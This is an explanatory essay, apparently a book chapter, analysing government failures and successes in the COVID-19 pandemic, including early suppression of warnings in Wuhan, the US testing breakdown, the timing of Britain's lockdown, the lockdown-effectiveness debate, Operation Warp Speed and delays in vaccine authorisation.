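On 30 December 2019 Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department of Wuhan Central Hospital, opened a pneumonia patient's laboratory report containing the words "SARS coronavirus". She circled the words and sent a photograph to a former classmate. The photograph reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at her hospital, who warned friends from medical school in a private chat group. The hospital reprimanded Ai. The police summoned Li, and on 3 January he signed a statement that he had spread untrue claims. He caught the virus and died on 7 February. In March, after a national investigation, the police withdrew their reprimand of Li.

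After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an online network through which hospitals could report dangerous infections directly to Beijing, because local officials might withhold bad news. But the New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals in Wuhan had deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the network. Wuhan announced no new cases for nearly two weeks in January, while the city and the province held their annual political meetings.

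Beijing was slow to tell the public too. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had the virus's genome by 5 January but was under orders not to publish it. A colleague in Australia posted it with his permission on 11 January, and the next day officials closed the laboratory for "rectification". On 14 January the country's top health official told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that they faced the most severe challenge since SARS, according to documents that the Associated Press obtained. The public did not hear until 20 January that the virus was spreading from person to person. Lai and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Nature* that China would have had 66 per cent fewer cases if it had begun its restrictions one week earlier, and 95 per cent fewer if it had begun them three weeks earlier.

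This was mainly a failure of incentives. Local officials had more to fear from an embarrassing report than from an outbreak. Scientists did not yet know how easily the virus spread, but the doctors knew enough to be alarmed, and the state had the capacity to act, as it showed on 23 January when it closed Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. Other countries lost perhaps three weeks because of the officials' silence. That silence does not explain those countries' later delay. The closing of Wuhan was widely reported, yet most European and American governments waited about seven more weeks before they imposed serious measures.

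### One test for the whole United States

The United States and South Korea each confirmed their first case on 20 January. By the middle of March, according to Reuters, South Korea had tested over 290,000 people, while the United States, with more than six times the population, had tested about 60,000.

The American shortage of tests began at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, which usually makes the first test for a new disease. According to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, the CDC gave the job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists. The laboratory was not set up to manufacture test kits and had no procedures for doing so. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some part-time.

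The scientists needed artificial viral material to check the kit. Outside manufacturers could not start for at least two weeks, so a second CDC laboratory made the viral material and the test's chemical ingredients at the same time and in the same space. It normally kept these jobs apart because a trace of viral material in the ingredients can make a clean sample test positive. Staff also worked from about four versions of the quality-control procedures, stored on two incompatible computer systems. The kits went out before the checks were finished.

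The FDA authorised the CDC's test kit on 4 February, one day after receiving the full application. By 12 February, 26 public health laboratories had reported that one component did not work. An FDA official who visited the CDC blamed contamination during manufacture. The CDC's scientists later agreed, but thought a design flaw might also have contributed. Accounts differ on when the CDC knew. G2 Intelligence's *CDC knowingly shipped flawed COVID-19 test kits to public labs* relays a National Public Radio report that a CDC scientist found on 6 February that the kit could fail up to 33 per cent of the time, and that the agency shipped it anyway. According to the inspector general, staff noticed the discrepancy only after shipping. If the radio report is right, poor judgement under pressure made a shortage of capacity worse.

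The faulty batch of CDC test kits would have done much less harm if laboratories had been able to use another test. Certified American laboratories could normally use tests they had developed themselves without asking the FDA. But once the health secretary declared an emergency for COVID-19 tests on 4 February, the FDA expected them to obtain an emergency authorisation first, so a declaration meant to speed up testing added a requirement. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) found that many laboratories did not know they could apply, and that most developers could not get the patient samples needed to validate their tests. The CDC's kit remained the only authorised test until 29 February.

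The FDA could have noticed sooner how few public laboratories were using the CDC's test kit. It assumed that dozens were, and learned from the news that the number was far lower. When the FDA asked the CDC on 21 February, the CDC replied that only seven were testing but that this met the nation's needs. The New York Times reported that Helen Chu, an infectious-disease researcher in Seattle, had been asking for weeks to test swabs from an existing flu study. She began testing without permission on 25 February and soon found a teenager who had caught the virus without travelling. State regulators then told her team to stop because their laboratory lacked a licence for clinical work.

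On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before they applied for authorization. Seven did so within a week and 245 by 11 May, while contractors made millions of the CDC's corrected tests in March. But after being too strict with tests for current infection, the agency was too lax with antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection. It let manufacturers sell them without any review, and by the end of April 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market, some of them poor. On 4 May the FDA began requiring applications again.

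The kit failed for lack of capacity, because a rich country had left the job to a handful of researchers. Relying entirely on one kit was an avoidable misjudgement, since South Korea had made the opposite choice. Its officials met more than 20 companies at a Seoul railway station on 27 January, promised them fast approval, and approved a first commercial test about a week later. South Korea had changed its law to allow such emergency approvals after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease.

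### Britain's late lockdown

British officials also thought they were ready. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, in which experts scored 195 countries, ranked the United States first for preparedness and the United Kingdom second. In July 2024 the first report of the UK's public inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, found that the government had prepared for the wrong disease. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, was written for influenza, and was meant to cope with the spread of a virus rather than prevent it.

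In November 2025, Hallett's second report, on decision-making, called February 2020 "a lost month", according to Markson's *Covid Inquiry* (Social Care Today, 2025). Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of the government's emergency committee that month, and work slowed during the half-term school holiday. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* attributes much of the delay to ministers not knowing how far the virus had spread, because the country tested so few people. But some of the ignorance came from inside the government. Markson reports the finding that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, gave Downing Street a false impression of what his department could cope with, and that the department's senior civil servant did not correct him.

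By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had thought. The government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. Hallett concluded that the order should have come a week earlier. Her executive summary said modelling had "established" that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July.

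In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock and colleagues (2021) fitted a model of the epidemic to English data, then reran it with different lockdown dates. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. Locking down a week later increased them to 132,800. Timing matters this much because an unchecked epidemic grows exponentially. If infections double every five days, waiting a week means starting the lockdown with 2.6 times as many infections.

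In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, published in February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation, the official watchdog for British statistics, said the report's summary overstated its certainty because no model can establish what would have happened. It also said the summary misdescribed the scenario. The modellers had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 deaths were not the effect of the legal order alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and promised stricter checks on statistics. He stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

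A separate modelling paper, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that acting a week earlier would have prevented even more deaths, 34,000 by 1 June, and might have shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35. It too assumed that the voluntary measures would have started earlier along with the compulsory ones. Acting a week earlier would very probably have saved thousands of lives in the first wave, but nobody knows how many of them depended on the compulsory measures. Knock and colleagues also warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had brought its autumn measures forward as well.

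By September 2020 ministers had tests, clear scientific advice and the experience of the spring. The Inquiry found that they nonetheless chose weak restrictions for England, and that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or even avoided the national one that began on 5 November. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October to act but waited until the 23rd, while Scotland quickly imposed strict local rules and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Lack of knowledge partly explains the delay in March, but the delay in October was bad judgement by a government in which the prime minister's circle often bypassed the cabinet.

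All four governments of the United Kingdom did better in 2021, when they postponed reopening so that more people could get vaccinated before the Delta variant spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) is still publishing its lessons. It reported on procurement in July and on the care sector in October 2026, and according to NEN's *COVID verdict*, its last report is due by the summer of 2027, more than seven years after the virus arrived.

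### China's exit from zero-Covid

China made the opposite mistake to Britain and kept its restrictions for too long. After Wuhan it tried to stamp out every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns, and it reported only about 5,200 deaths by early December 2022. But the Omicron variant spread too easily for this to keep working. China had a warning early that year from Hong Kong, where immunity was low, many old people were unvaccinated, and about 9,000 people died within a few months. Even so, by the end of November only about 40 per cent of mainland Chinese over 80 had received a booster dose.

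After a deadly fire in a locked-down district of Ürümqi set off protests in several cities, the government dropped most of its rules on 7 December, in winter, when many pharmacies were short of fever medicine. It later reported just over 80,000 deaths in hospitals. Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Network Open*, estimated about 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, with a range of 710,000 to 4.43 million. They had no official death records, so they used obituaries of university employees and internet searches for funeral services.

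Chinese officials knew how to end zero-COVID more safely, because Singapore, Australia and New Zealand had already reopened after vaccinating their elderly. They also had the capacity to do the same, having tested whole cities in a few days. But Xi Jinping had personally championed the policy, and local leaders lost their jobs for outbreaks, not for failing to plan an exit. The incentives that had led officials to hide the virus in January 2020 also discouraged them from preparing to live with it. Still, the policy as a whole was not simply a disaster, since on the central estimate even the exit wave killed well under half as many people per head as COVID-19 killed in the United States.

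### Did the restrictions work?

The British finding that lockdown came too late assumes that lockdowns save many lives, and researchers still disagree about whether they do. Much of the argument concerns *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when *R* is above one and shrinks when it is below one.

Flaxman and colleagues published the best-known estimate in *Nature* in June 2020. According to *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies*, they worked backwards from reported deaths in 11 European countries up to 4 May to find how R had changed, and compared the result with a hypothetical epidemic without interventions. *The coronavirus response*, a critical paper, quotes their main findings that interventions had averted 3.1 million deaths and that lockdown had cut transmission by 81 per cent. The model could not separate the effects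 of the other measures because governments had introduced them so close together.

Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, objected that R falls by itself as the virus runs out of people to infect, and that Flaxman's model left this out. This can have made only a modest difference in the spring of 2020, because Flaxman estimated that no more than about 4 per cent of people in these countries had caught the virus by then. Voluntary caution is a more serious problem for the model, because R also fell in Sweden, which never ordered people to stay at home. In the United States, Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) compared visits to shops on either side of county and state borders where the rules differed. Visits fell by 60 per cent, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the drop. The figure of 3.1 million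 lives saved therefore comes from a comparison with a Europe in which people did not become more cautious as the hospitals filled up.

Other assumptions matter almost as much. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, a paper opposed to lockdowns, cites a reanalysis that allowed for differences in how easily people catch the virus or how many others they meet, and estimated 132,400 lives saved. On the other side, *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* found that R was still clearly above one just before lockdown in 15 of 19 European countries, so in most places caution and milder measures had not yet been enough to bring it below one.

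The economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke published a meta-analysis in 2022 and revised it in 2023. They searched thousands of papers and kept 22 that compared actual deaths in places with stricter and looser rules, excluding epidemic models. They concluded that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States in the spring of 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2 per cent. Critics argued that excluding epidemic models left out most of the evidence on timing, and that a single study dominated one of the main averages in the first version. Comparisons of deaths can also mislead because governments often imposed the strictest rules where the epidemic was already worst.

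The two camps are partly answering different questions. Flaxman compared lockdown with people carrying on as normal, whereas Herby and his co-authors compared it with a policy of mostly advice. Suppose R is 3 if nobody takes care, 1.2 if people are cautious, and 0.8 under a stay-at-home order. The order then cuts R by 73 per cent compared with normal life, but by only a third compared with voluntary caution. That third can still be decisive, because after ten rounds of infection 100 cases become about 620 at an R of 1.2 and about 11 at an R of 0.8. Where caution has already pushed R below one, the order adds much less. *Estimating time-dependent contact* found something like this on the island of Ireland. Starting most lockdowns a week earlier would have kept many people out of hospital, but the result was inconclusive for the second lockdown, before which people had already been cutting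 their contacts.

UnHerd (2025) called the Inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths "simply not credible", arguing that a policy which cuts deaths by about 3 per cent could not have halved them if it had begun a week earlier. But in the British scenario the voluntary measures also began earlier. And an average over places that acted at different stages is a poor guide to the effect of acting a week earlier in one country where infections were doubling every few days.

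An August 2023 review by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, found that stay-at-home orders, distancing and limits on gatherings were repeatedly associated with large falls in transmission, particularly when governments combined them and acted early. Most of the studies were observational, and the review assessed effects on transmission but not social and economic costs.

Those costs are central to *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee. They point out that pandemic planners before 2020 doubted long closures and warned of their costs, and that governments set their plans aside within weeks. They also argue that senior scientists treated critics as a danger to the public instead of debating them. They find that American states with longer stay-at-home orders did not have lower COVID-19 death rates before vaccines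 were available. But the first wave hit New York and its neighbours before anyone could prepare, and these states then kept strict rules, which weakens the comparison. In a *Lancet* study of the American states through July 2022, Bollyky and colleagues (2023) linked restrictions to fewer infections, but linked fewer deaths to vaccination.

Macedo and Lee make a stronger case about how governments made decisions. When the UK's four governments locked down, none had a strategy for when or how to end the lockdown. In March 2020 they had days to act and little evidence. But six months later they could have published estimates of each measure's benefits and harms, and invited criticism of those estimates.

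### Schools

School closures are the clearest example of governments failing to weigh the harm a restriction could do. Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35 per cent of a normal year's learning. The loss appeared early in the pandemic, and pupils had not made it up by the time the studies ended. It was greater among poorer children and in mathematics. In Sweden, which kept its primary schools open, a study of about 97,000 pupils found no loss in reading. However, in its international test results for 2022, the OECD saw no clear difference in trends between countries with short closures and countries with long ones.

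The benefits of closing schools are harder to find. *Responses to COVID-19 with probabilistic programming* cites a Japanese study that could not show that closures had reduced infections there. Closing schools in March 2020 was reasonable, since children spread influenza efficiently and nobody yet knew whether they spread this virus the same way. But Denmark began reopening primary schools in April, and cases kept falling. England reopened its pubs on 4 July, but most pupils did not return to school until September. *Briefing*, by the children's rights group CRAE, summarises the Inquiry's finding that the government neither anticipated the harm to children nor did enough to limit it.

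Hartney and Finger (2022) found that American school districts' decisions to stay closed in the autumn of 2020 followed local party loyalties and the strength of teachers' unions much more closely than local infection rates. This points to political incentives, since teachers and worried parents could vote and organise but children who were falling behind could not.

### Who did well, and why

The countries that experts had rated as best prepared did not reliably do better. In an earlier *Lancet* study, Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They used estimates of all infections, because official counts depend on how much a country tests, and adjusted for conditions that governments could not change quickly, such as the age of the population. They then checked which features of a country were associated with fewer infections or fewer deaths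 per infection.

Countries' scores on the Global Health Security Index and a similar assessment by the World Health Organization did not predict their COVID-19 infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government, and especially where they trusted each other. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that the world would have had about 13 per cent fewer infections if every country had reached Denmark's level of trust in government, and about 40 per cent fewer if every country had reached its level of trust between people. Countries with less corruption also had fewer infections, and among richer countries, those with more trust had higher vaccination rates.

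These calculations hold only if trust caused the difference, which a comparison of countries cannot establish. People may trust each other because their country is orderly and fairly equal, and those conditions, rather than trust, may have slowed the virus. Surveys of trust are also less reliable where criticising the government is risky. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained. The finding on preparedness is also unsettled. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, used excess deaths, adjusted more fully for age, and found that countries with higher scores on the Index did have lower mortality. Some of the researchers had ties to the team behind the Index, but their method addresses the tendency of countries with good health systems to record a larger share of their deaths.

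A preparedness score measures whether a country has laboratories and plans, but not whether its leaders will use them. The United States had the laboratories in February 2020 but told most of them to wait. Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, because of online rumours and its memory of SARS, and recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. New Zealand locked down in late March, when it had about 200 cases and no deaths, and then returned to nearly normal life for more than a year behind closed borders. Being islands helped both a great deal, but Britain is also an island and left its borders largely open that spring.

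Norway and Denmark, which are not islands, also acted early, and by the end of 2020 Norway's death rate was about a tenth of Sweden's. Sweden's commission of inquiry concluded in 2022 that the country had been right to rely mainly on advice but should have taken stronger measures in the first weeks. From 2020 to 2022 Sweden had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in Europe, so a trusting population and a good health service seem to have made up for much of the slow start. These governments disagreed about how much to compel people, but most of the successful ones acted before they were certain, and most people then cooperated.

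### Where the virus came from

Nobody has settled whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or a research accident. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, and most virologists who have published on the question favour an animal origin. Wuhan also has a leading coronavirus laboratory. American intelligence agencies are divided, and the CIA said in January 2025 that it leaned towards a research accident, with low confidence. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's expert group judged that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals. It did not rule out a research accident, because China had not provided the requested early genetic sequences or information about its laboratories.

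Even if the virus came from the market, the laboratory question affects how far people can rely on states, because governments fund much of the world's riskiest pathogen research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan through the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance. There is no evidence that this work produced the virus. But in January 2023 the health department's inspector general found that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively, and that EcoHealth had submitted one progress report nearly two years late. The department later barred EcoHealth from federal funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with weak oversight.

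In the earlier cases, states were slow to control a danger from outside. Here the state may have been helping to create one, and the agencies that understood the research best also sponsored it, so they had good reason to hope it was harmless. In China, the government that ran the laboratory also controlled the evidence. In the United States, a board that neither runs airlines nor certifies planes investigates aircraft crashes. No international body has a comparable right to enter a laboratory after a suspected leak, so the expert group could only request access.

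## COVID-19 vaccines: fast development and slow permission

The American government sent out faulty tests in February 2020, but it had two working vaccines by December. Operation Warp Speed, the programme that paid for much of the vaccine effort, is some of the best recent evidence that a state can speed up the development of a protective technology. But people had to wait for official permission before they could get the vaccines, and critics argue that this delay caused many deaths.

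### How Operation Warp Speed worked

The US health and defence departments announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. Some officials had nicknamed it after the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme. Vaccine developers usually finish one step before they pay for the next, because most candidates fail and the later steps cost the most. If a company builds a factory during trials and the vaccine fails, it may lose the money it spent on the factory. Warp Speed shifted much of that financial risk to taxpayers.

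Operation Warp Speed's officials backed several vaccines at once. General Gustave Perna, who ran operations, told the Senate that the plan was to fund two candidates for each of four technologies. Perna (2021), in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, also says this improved the chance of finding a suitable vaccine for each age group. The programme ended up with six candidates and three technologies, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. One technology was messenger RNA (mRNA), which no licensed vaccine had used before. It instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. If each of six candidates had an independent 40 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 95 per cent. The real chances were not independent,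 because all six candidates targeted the same protein.

The companies also overlapped their trials. One told GAO that it would normally spend six months reviewing mid-stage results before starting the final trial, but that this time it took three weeks. Every company still tested its vaccine on a small group first. The final trials enrolled 30,000 to 50,000 people each, and the organisers chose sites using epidemic forecasts, because a trial produces results sooner where more people are catching the virus.

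Meanwhile, the government bought doses that did not yet exist. By November 2020 it had committed about $12.8 billion to development and an initial 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). The terms varied by company. Pfizer took no American money for development and agreed to sell doses for $19.50 each, with the government paying on delivery and only for authorised doses. Moderna, a much smaller company, got $430 million for trials and other development work, then payments as it reached production milestones. It would also get an extra $3 a dose if it won authorisation by the end of January 2021. Perna put the total value of contracts at more than $31 billion by February 2021.

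The army mostly handled planning and removed obstacles. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and the Defense Department lent 16 quality-control staff to two plants. Officials gave 18 supply contracts priority under the Defense Production Act, so suppliers had to fill those orders first. Deliveries of both the Pfizer and the Moderna vaccine began within 24 hours of authorisation.

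Both vaccines were about 95 per cent effective in their trials, but production fell short. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientist, had promised "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, and BioCentury notes that he was too optimistic by an order of magnitude. About 20 million had arrived by then. By the middle of January, states had received 31 million doses but had given only 12 million, according to *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*. Local officials complained to GAO that they often did not know how many doses were coming, or when.

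### What the state did and what the companies did

Only a state could order a supplier to put one customer ahead of the rest, shield manufacturers from most lawsuits, or authorise an unlicensed vaccine. A group of insurers or foundations could in principle have paid for the factories, but none offered close to $20 billion for vaccines that might all have failed.

The companies brought the science that made fast development possible. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compared Moderna and BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner, with a Japanese company that had failed to produce an mRNA vaccine quickly. The two successful companies had spent years studying mRNA and testing it in people against other diseases. But their work was partly public, since government scientists contributed to Moderna's vaccine, the Pentagon's research agency had awarded the company a grant of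 up to $24.6 million in 2013, and the German government supported BioNTech.

Pfizer's vaccine came first and was developed without American government money, so the state cannot take all the credit. But Pfizer had a guaranteed buyer and, unlike Moderna, was rich enough to pay for its own trials. The government did best as a customer that knew what it wanted and let rivals compete to supply it. Hayek's objection to central planning is weakest here, because officials did not have to guess which method would work.

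They were less careful about what the public would get in return. The contracts gave the government some rights to have another manufacturer make a vaccine if a company abandoned it, but GAO found that these rights did not apply if a company sharply raised its price later. *If Left Unchecked* (Ramachandran, 2023) recounts the outcry in January 2023 over Moderna's plan to raise the price of its vaccine by nearly 400 per cent.

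### How many lives the vaccines saved

The two best-known estimates of how many deaths the vaccines prevented differ by a factor of about eight. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated 19.8 million in the year from 8 December 2020. HealthDay (2025) reports that John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues estimated 2.5 million, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, over a period nearly four times as long.

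Watson and colleagues modeled the epidemic in 185 countries, leaving out China. They adjusted the model to match each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, and then ran it again without vaccines. Deaths rose from 11.6 million to 31.4 million, which implies that vaccines saved 19.8 million lives. When they used officially reported COVID-19 deaths, which many poor countries undercount, the estimate fell to 14.4 million.

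Ioannidis's team used population data instead. According to Medical Dialogues, they estimated how many people had died of COVID-19 and whether those people had been vaccinated before infection, and compared this with a modelled scenario without vaccines.

The fact that vaccinated people also infect fewer others cannot explain much of the gap, because Watson's team attributed 15.5 million of their 19.8 million prevented deaths to the direct protection of the people vaccinated. They also assumed that without vaccines the virus would have had the same opportunities to spread as it had in 2021, when many governments lifted restrictions *because* people were vaccinated. This assumption probably matters more, since with no vaccine and full hospitals, governments would have kept more restrictions and people would have stayed at home more. Flaxman's estimate for lockdowns had the same weakness.

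The two teams' leading authors have also taken different sides in a long argument about how deadly the virus is. Ioannidis has for years estimated that a smaller share of infected people die than most epidemiologists do, and if the virus is less deadly, there are fewer deaths for vaccines to prevent. Watson's team confirmed that their result rises and falls with the share of infected people who die.

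The vaccines also look less effective per dose over the longer period. Ioannidis's team found one death averted for every 5,400 doses, while Watson's figures work out at one for every 280. By 2023 most doses were going to people who already had some immunity, and the variant was milder. HealthDay quotes the senior author, Stefania Boccia, as calling her team's estimates "substantially more conservative" than those for the first year. She still found an important benefit, about 90 per cent of it among people over 60.

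Watson's figure probably overstates how many people would have died without vaccines, though preventing some of those deaths would have required longer lockdowns. The programme was good value on either estimate. If the vaccines had saved only 100,000 Americans, $31 billion would come to $310,000 per life saved, and American agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved.

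### The wait for authorisation

Pfizer applied to the FDA on 20 November 2020, and the agency authorised the vaccine three weeks later, on 11 December. Moderna applied on 30 November and received authorisation on 18 December. British regulators, who had been reviewing Pfizer's data as they came in, authorised its vaccine on 2 December.

Some of the waiting came before the application, because the FDA had told companies in October to follow half of their trial participants for at least two months after the last dose. Pfizer applied as soon as it could meet that condition. Two months was already a concession. The agency typically wants six months of safety data for a full licence, though GAO notes that most side effects appear within six weeks. After Pfizer applied, FDA staff reanalysed the raw data rather than rely on the company's summary, and held a public meeting of outside experts on 10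 December.

In the middle of December the virus was killing about 20,000 Americans a week. A week's delay in authorisation would have caused that many deaths only if authorisation had made the whole country immune overnight.

Authorising the vaccine on 4 December instead of the 11th would have prevented deaths mostly around the beginning of February. People needed a second dose three weeks after the first and about another week to become fully protected, and those who die of COVID-19 typically do so about three weeks after infection. GAO and its earlier audit give 449,020 American deaths by 5 February 2021 and just over 545,000 by 27 March, or about 13,400 a week between those dates. That is the more relevant toll, though it slightly understates the benefit because even one dose gives some protection.

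Limited supply reduces the estimate of lives saved much further. Earlier authorization would have released the stock already in freezers, which was enough for roughly 3 million first doses. It would not have sped up production, so later shipments would have arrived when they did. About 80 per cent of the dead were over 65, an age group of some 55 million. If all 3 million doses had gone to people of that age and protected 95 per cent of them, the extra week would have saved about 560 lives.

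| What a week's earlier authorisation is assumed to do | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| Make everyone immune at once, in mid-December | 20,000 |
| Make everyone immune a week earlier, with the normal delay | 13,400 |
| Move the whole vaccination campaign forward by a week | up to 7,100 |
| Release only the doses in stock a week earlier | about 560 |

The third row covers the possibility that poor organisation, rather than a shortage of vaccine, limited vaccinations. Doses were going unused in mid-January, which suggests that clinics needed practice, and an earlier start would have given them some. The row assumes that each of the 70 per cent of people over 65 who were vaccinated by late March would have gained a week of protection. The true figure would be lower, since weekly deaths had fallen by the time many of them became immune. The figure in the last row could be too low if nursing homes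 had received most of the early doses, because their residents were dying at a far higher rate than other old people.

So the delay probably caused between several hundred and a few thousand deaths a week. A three-week delay would not have caused three times as many deaths as a one-week delay, because fewer doses were ready in the earlier weeks. Scarcity would be less of an excuse for a slow AI regulator, since a company can offer a finished model to millions of people on the day it gets permission.

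The rules for using scarce doses may have mattered more than the date of authorisation. On 30 December Britain decided to delay second doses for up to 12 weeks so that more people could get a first one quickly. The FDA refused to do the same because 98 per cent of Pfizer's trial participants had received both doses on schedule, so nobody knew how long one dose would protect. That was correct, but later evidence favoured the British decision, since one dose prevented many hospital admissions and a longer gap produced a stronger antibody response.

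### Pauses and challenge trials

AstraZeneca halted its trials in September 2020 after a British volunteer developed a neurological illness. Britain let its trial restart within a week, but the FDA kept the American one on hold until 23 October. The company never obtained authorisation in the United States, which had ordered 300 million doses.

In March 2021 Germany, France, Italy and several other countries stopped giving the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. The European Medicines Agency said on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of these countries resumed within days. The danger was real, and by the end of March British regulators had counted 79 cases, 19 of them fatal, among some 20 million doses. This was a reason for a healthy 25-year-old in a place with few infections to choose another vaccine. But stopping injections at every age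 made little sense, because COVID-19 was much more dangerous than the clots for a 75-year-old in the middle of a wave.

American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April, after six reported cases of a similar clot among nearly 7 million doses, and lifted the pause ten days later. They used the time to warn doctors that the usual treatment for clots could make these worse. The country lost fewer vaccinations to the pause than Europe did to its own, because it had backed several vaccines and had plenty of Pfizer and Moderna doses by then.

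Critics see human challenge trials as the other missed opportunity. In these trials, researchers vaccinate healthy young volunteers and then deliberately infect them. This could show whether a vaccine works within weeks, because researchers don't have to wait for natural infections. The ethicist Nir Eyal and two colleagues proposed such trials in March 2020, and tens of thousands of people offered to take part. Britain began the first COVID-19 challenge trial only in March 2021, and it exposed 36 volunteers to the virus without testing a vaccine. Of the 34 included in the analysis, 18 became infected and none fell seriously ill.

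Opponents of challenge trials said in 2020 that there was no reliable treatment if a volunteer became very sick, and that success in the young might not carry over to the old. The first objection was not decisive, because society lets adults take comparable risks for others, as firefighters and kidney donors do. But researchers would have needed months to grow a suitable strain and find a safe dose, and thousands of ordinary participants to look for rarer side effects. The large trials also finished quickly because the epidemic was so bad. Challenge trials might have helped officials pick the best vaccine candidates in the summer, but they would have saved many lives only if factories had also been ready sooner.

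### Whether haste would have destroyed trust

Regulators answer that a vaccine is useless if people refuse it. Officials who approve too quickly attract more blame than those who wait, but the FDA also had a particular reason for caution in the autumn of 2020, because President Trump was pressing for a vaccine before the November election. In a Pew survey that September, only 51 per cent of Americans said they would take one, down from 72 per cent in May, and most worried more that approval would come too fast than too slowly. Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccines, said he would resign rather than approve an unproven vaccine.

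A small loss of trust could outweigh the gain from speed. If vaccination saved 500,000 Americans in its first year, losing 1 per cent of that benefit because a rushed decision frightened people off would have meant 5,000 more deaths. That is near the top of the range for deaths from a week's delay. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the final trial. By the following spring a majority of Russians told pollsters they did not want it, although many already distrusted their government.

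Britain's experience counts against the stronger version of this argument. It authorised Pfizer's vaccine nine days before the United States and had one of the highest uptakes in the world. A visible pause can also damage trust. After the suspensions of March 2021, YouGov found that 55 per cent of Germans and 61 per cent of the French considered the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe. The two-month rule and the public meeting were probably worth the delay, because they gave a suspicious public something to check. The three weeks of review are harder to defend, because Britain had shown that regulators could do much of the work before the application arrived.

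### What became of the capacity

The state began to lose its new skill almost at once. The health department took sole responsibility for the programme at the start of 2022, and HSToday reported that GAO could not tell whether the health department was ready to do the work the Defense Department had led.

On 5 August 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that his department would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The projects belonged to BARDA, the federal agency that funds medical defences against pandemics and had helped fund Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Kennedy said mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways, and that the money would go to other types of vaccine. A few contracts near completion could continue. In May the department had already cancelled awards of over $700 million to Moderna, chiefly for a bird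 flu vaccine.

Protection against infection does fade within months, as he said, but protection against severe illness lasts longer. The main advantage of mRNA in a pandemic is that developers can redesign a vaccine within days of seeing a new virus's genome. Warp Speed had spread its money across several technologies because nobody knew which would work. Giving up the fastest one removes that safeguard, however good the others are.

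The knowledge survives, since Moderna and Pfizer still make mRNA vaccines. In December 2025 CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, offered Moderna up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of its bird flu vaccine, far less than the American award it partly replaces. Universities still held federal grants for the underlying research in 2026, though Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, warned that increased scrutiny of this funding could threaten decades of progress.

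President Trump launched Warp Speed, and his own health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., later ended these projects without needing a vote in Congress. Companies that built factories in 2020 because they trusted the government to buy their vaccines may ask for more money in advance next time.

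## War: weapons programmes, nuclear near misses and AI targeting

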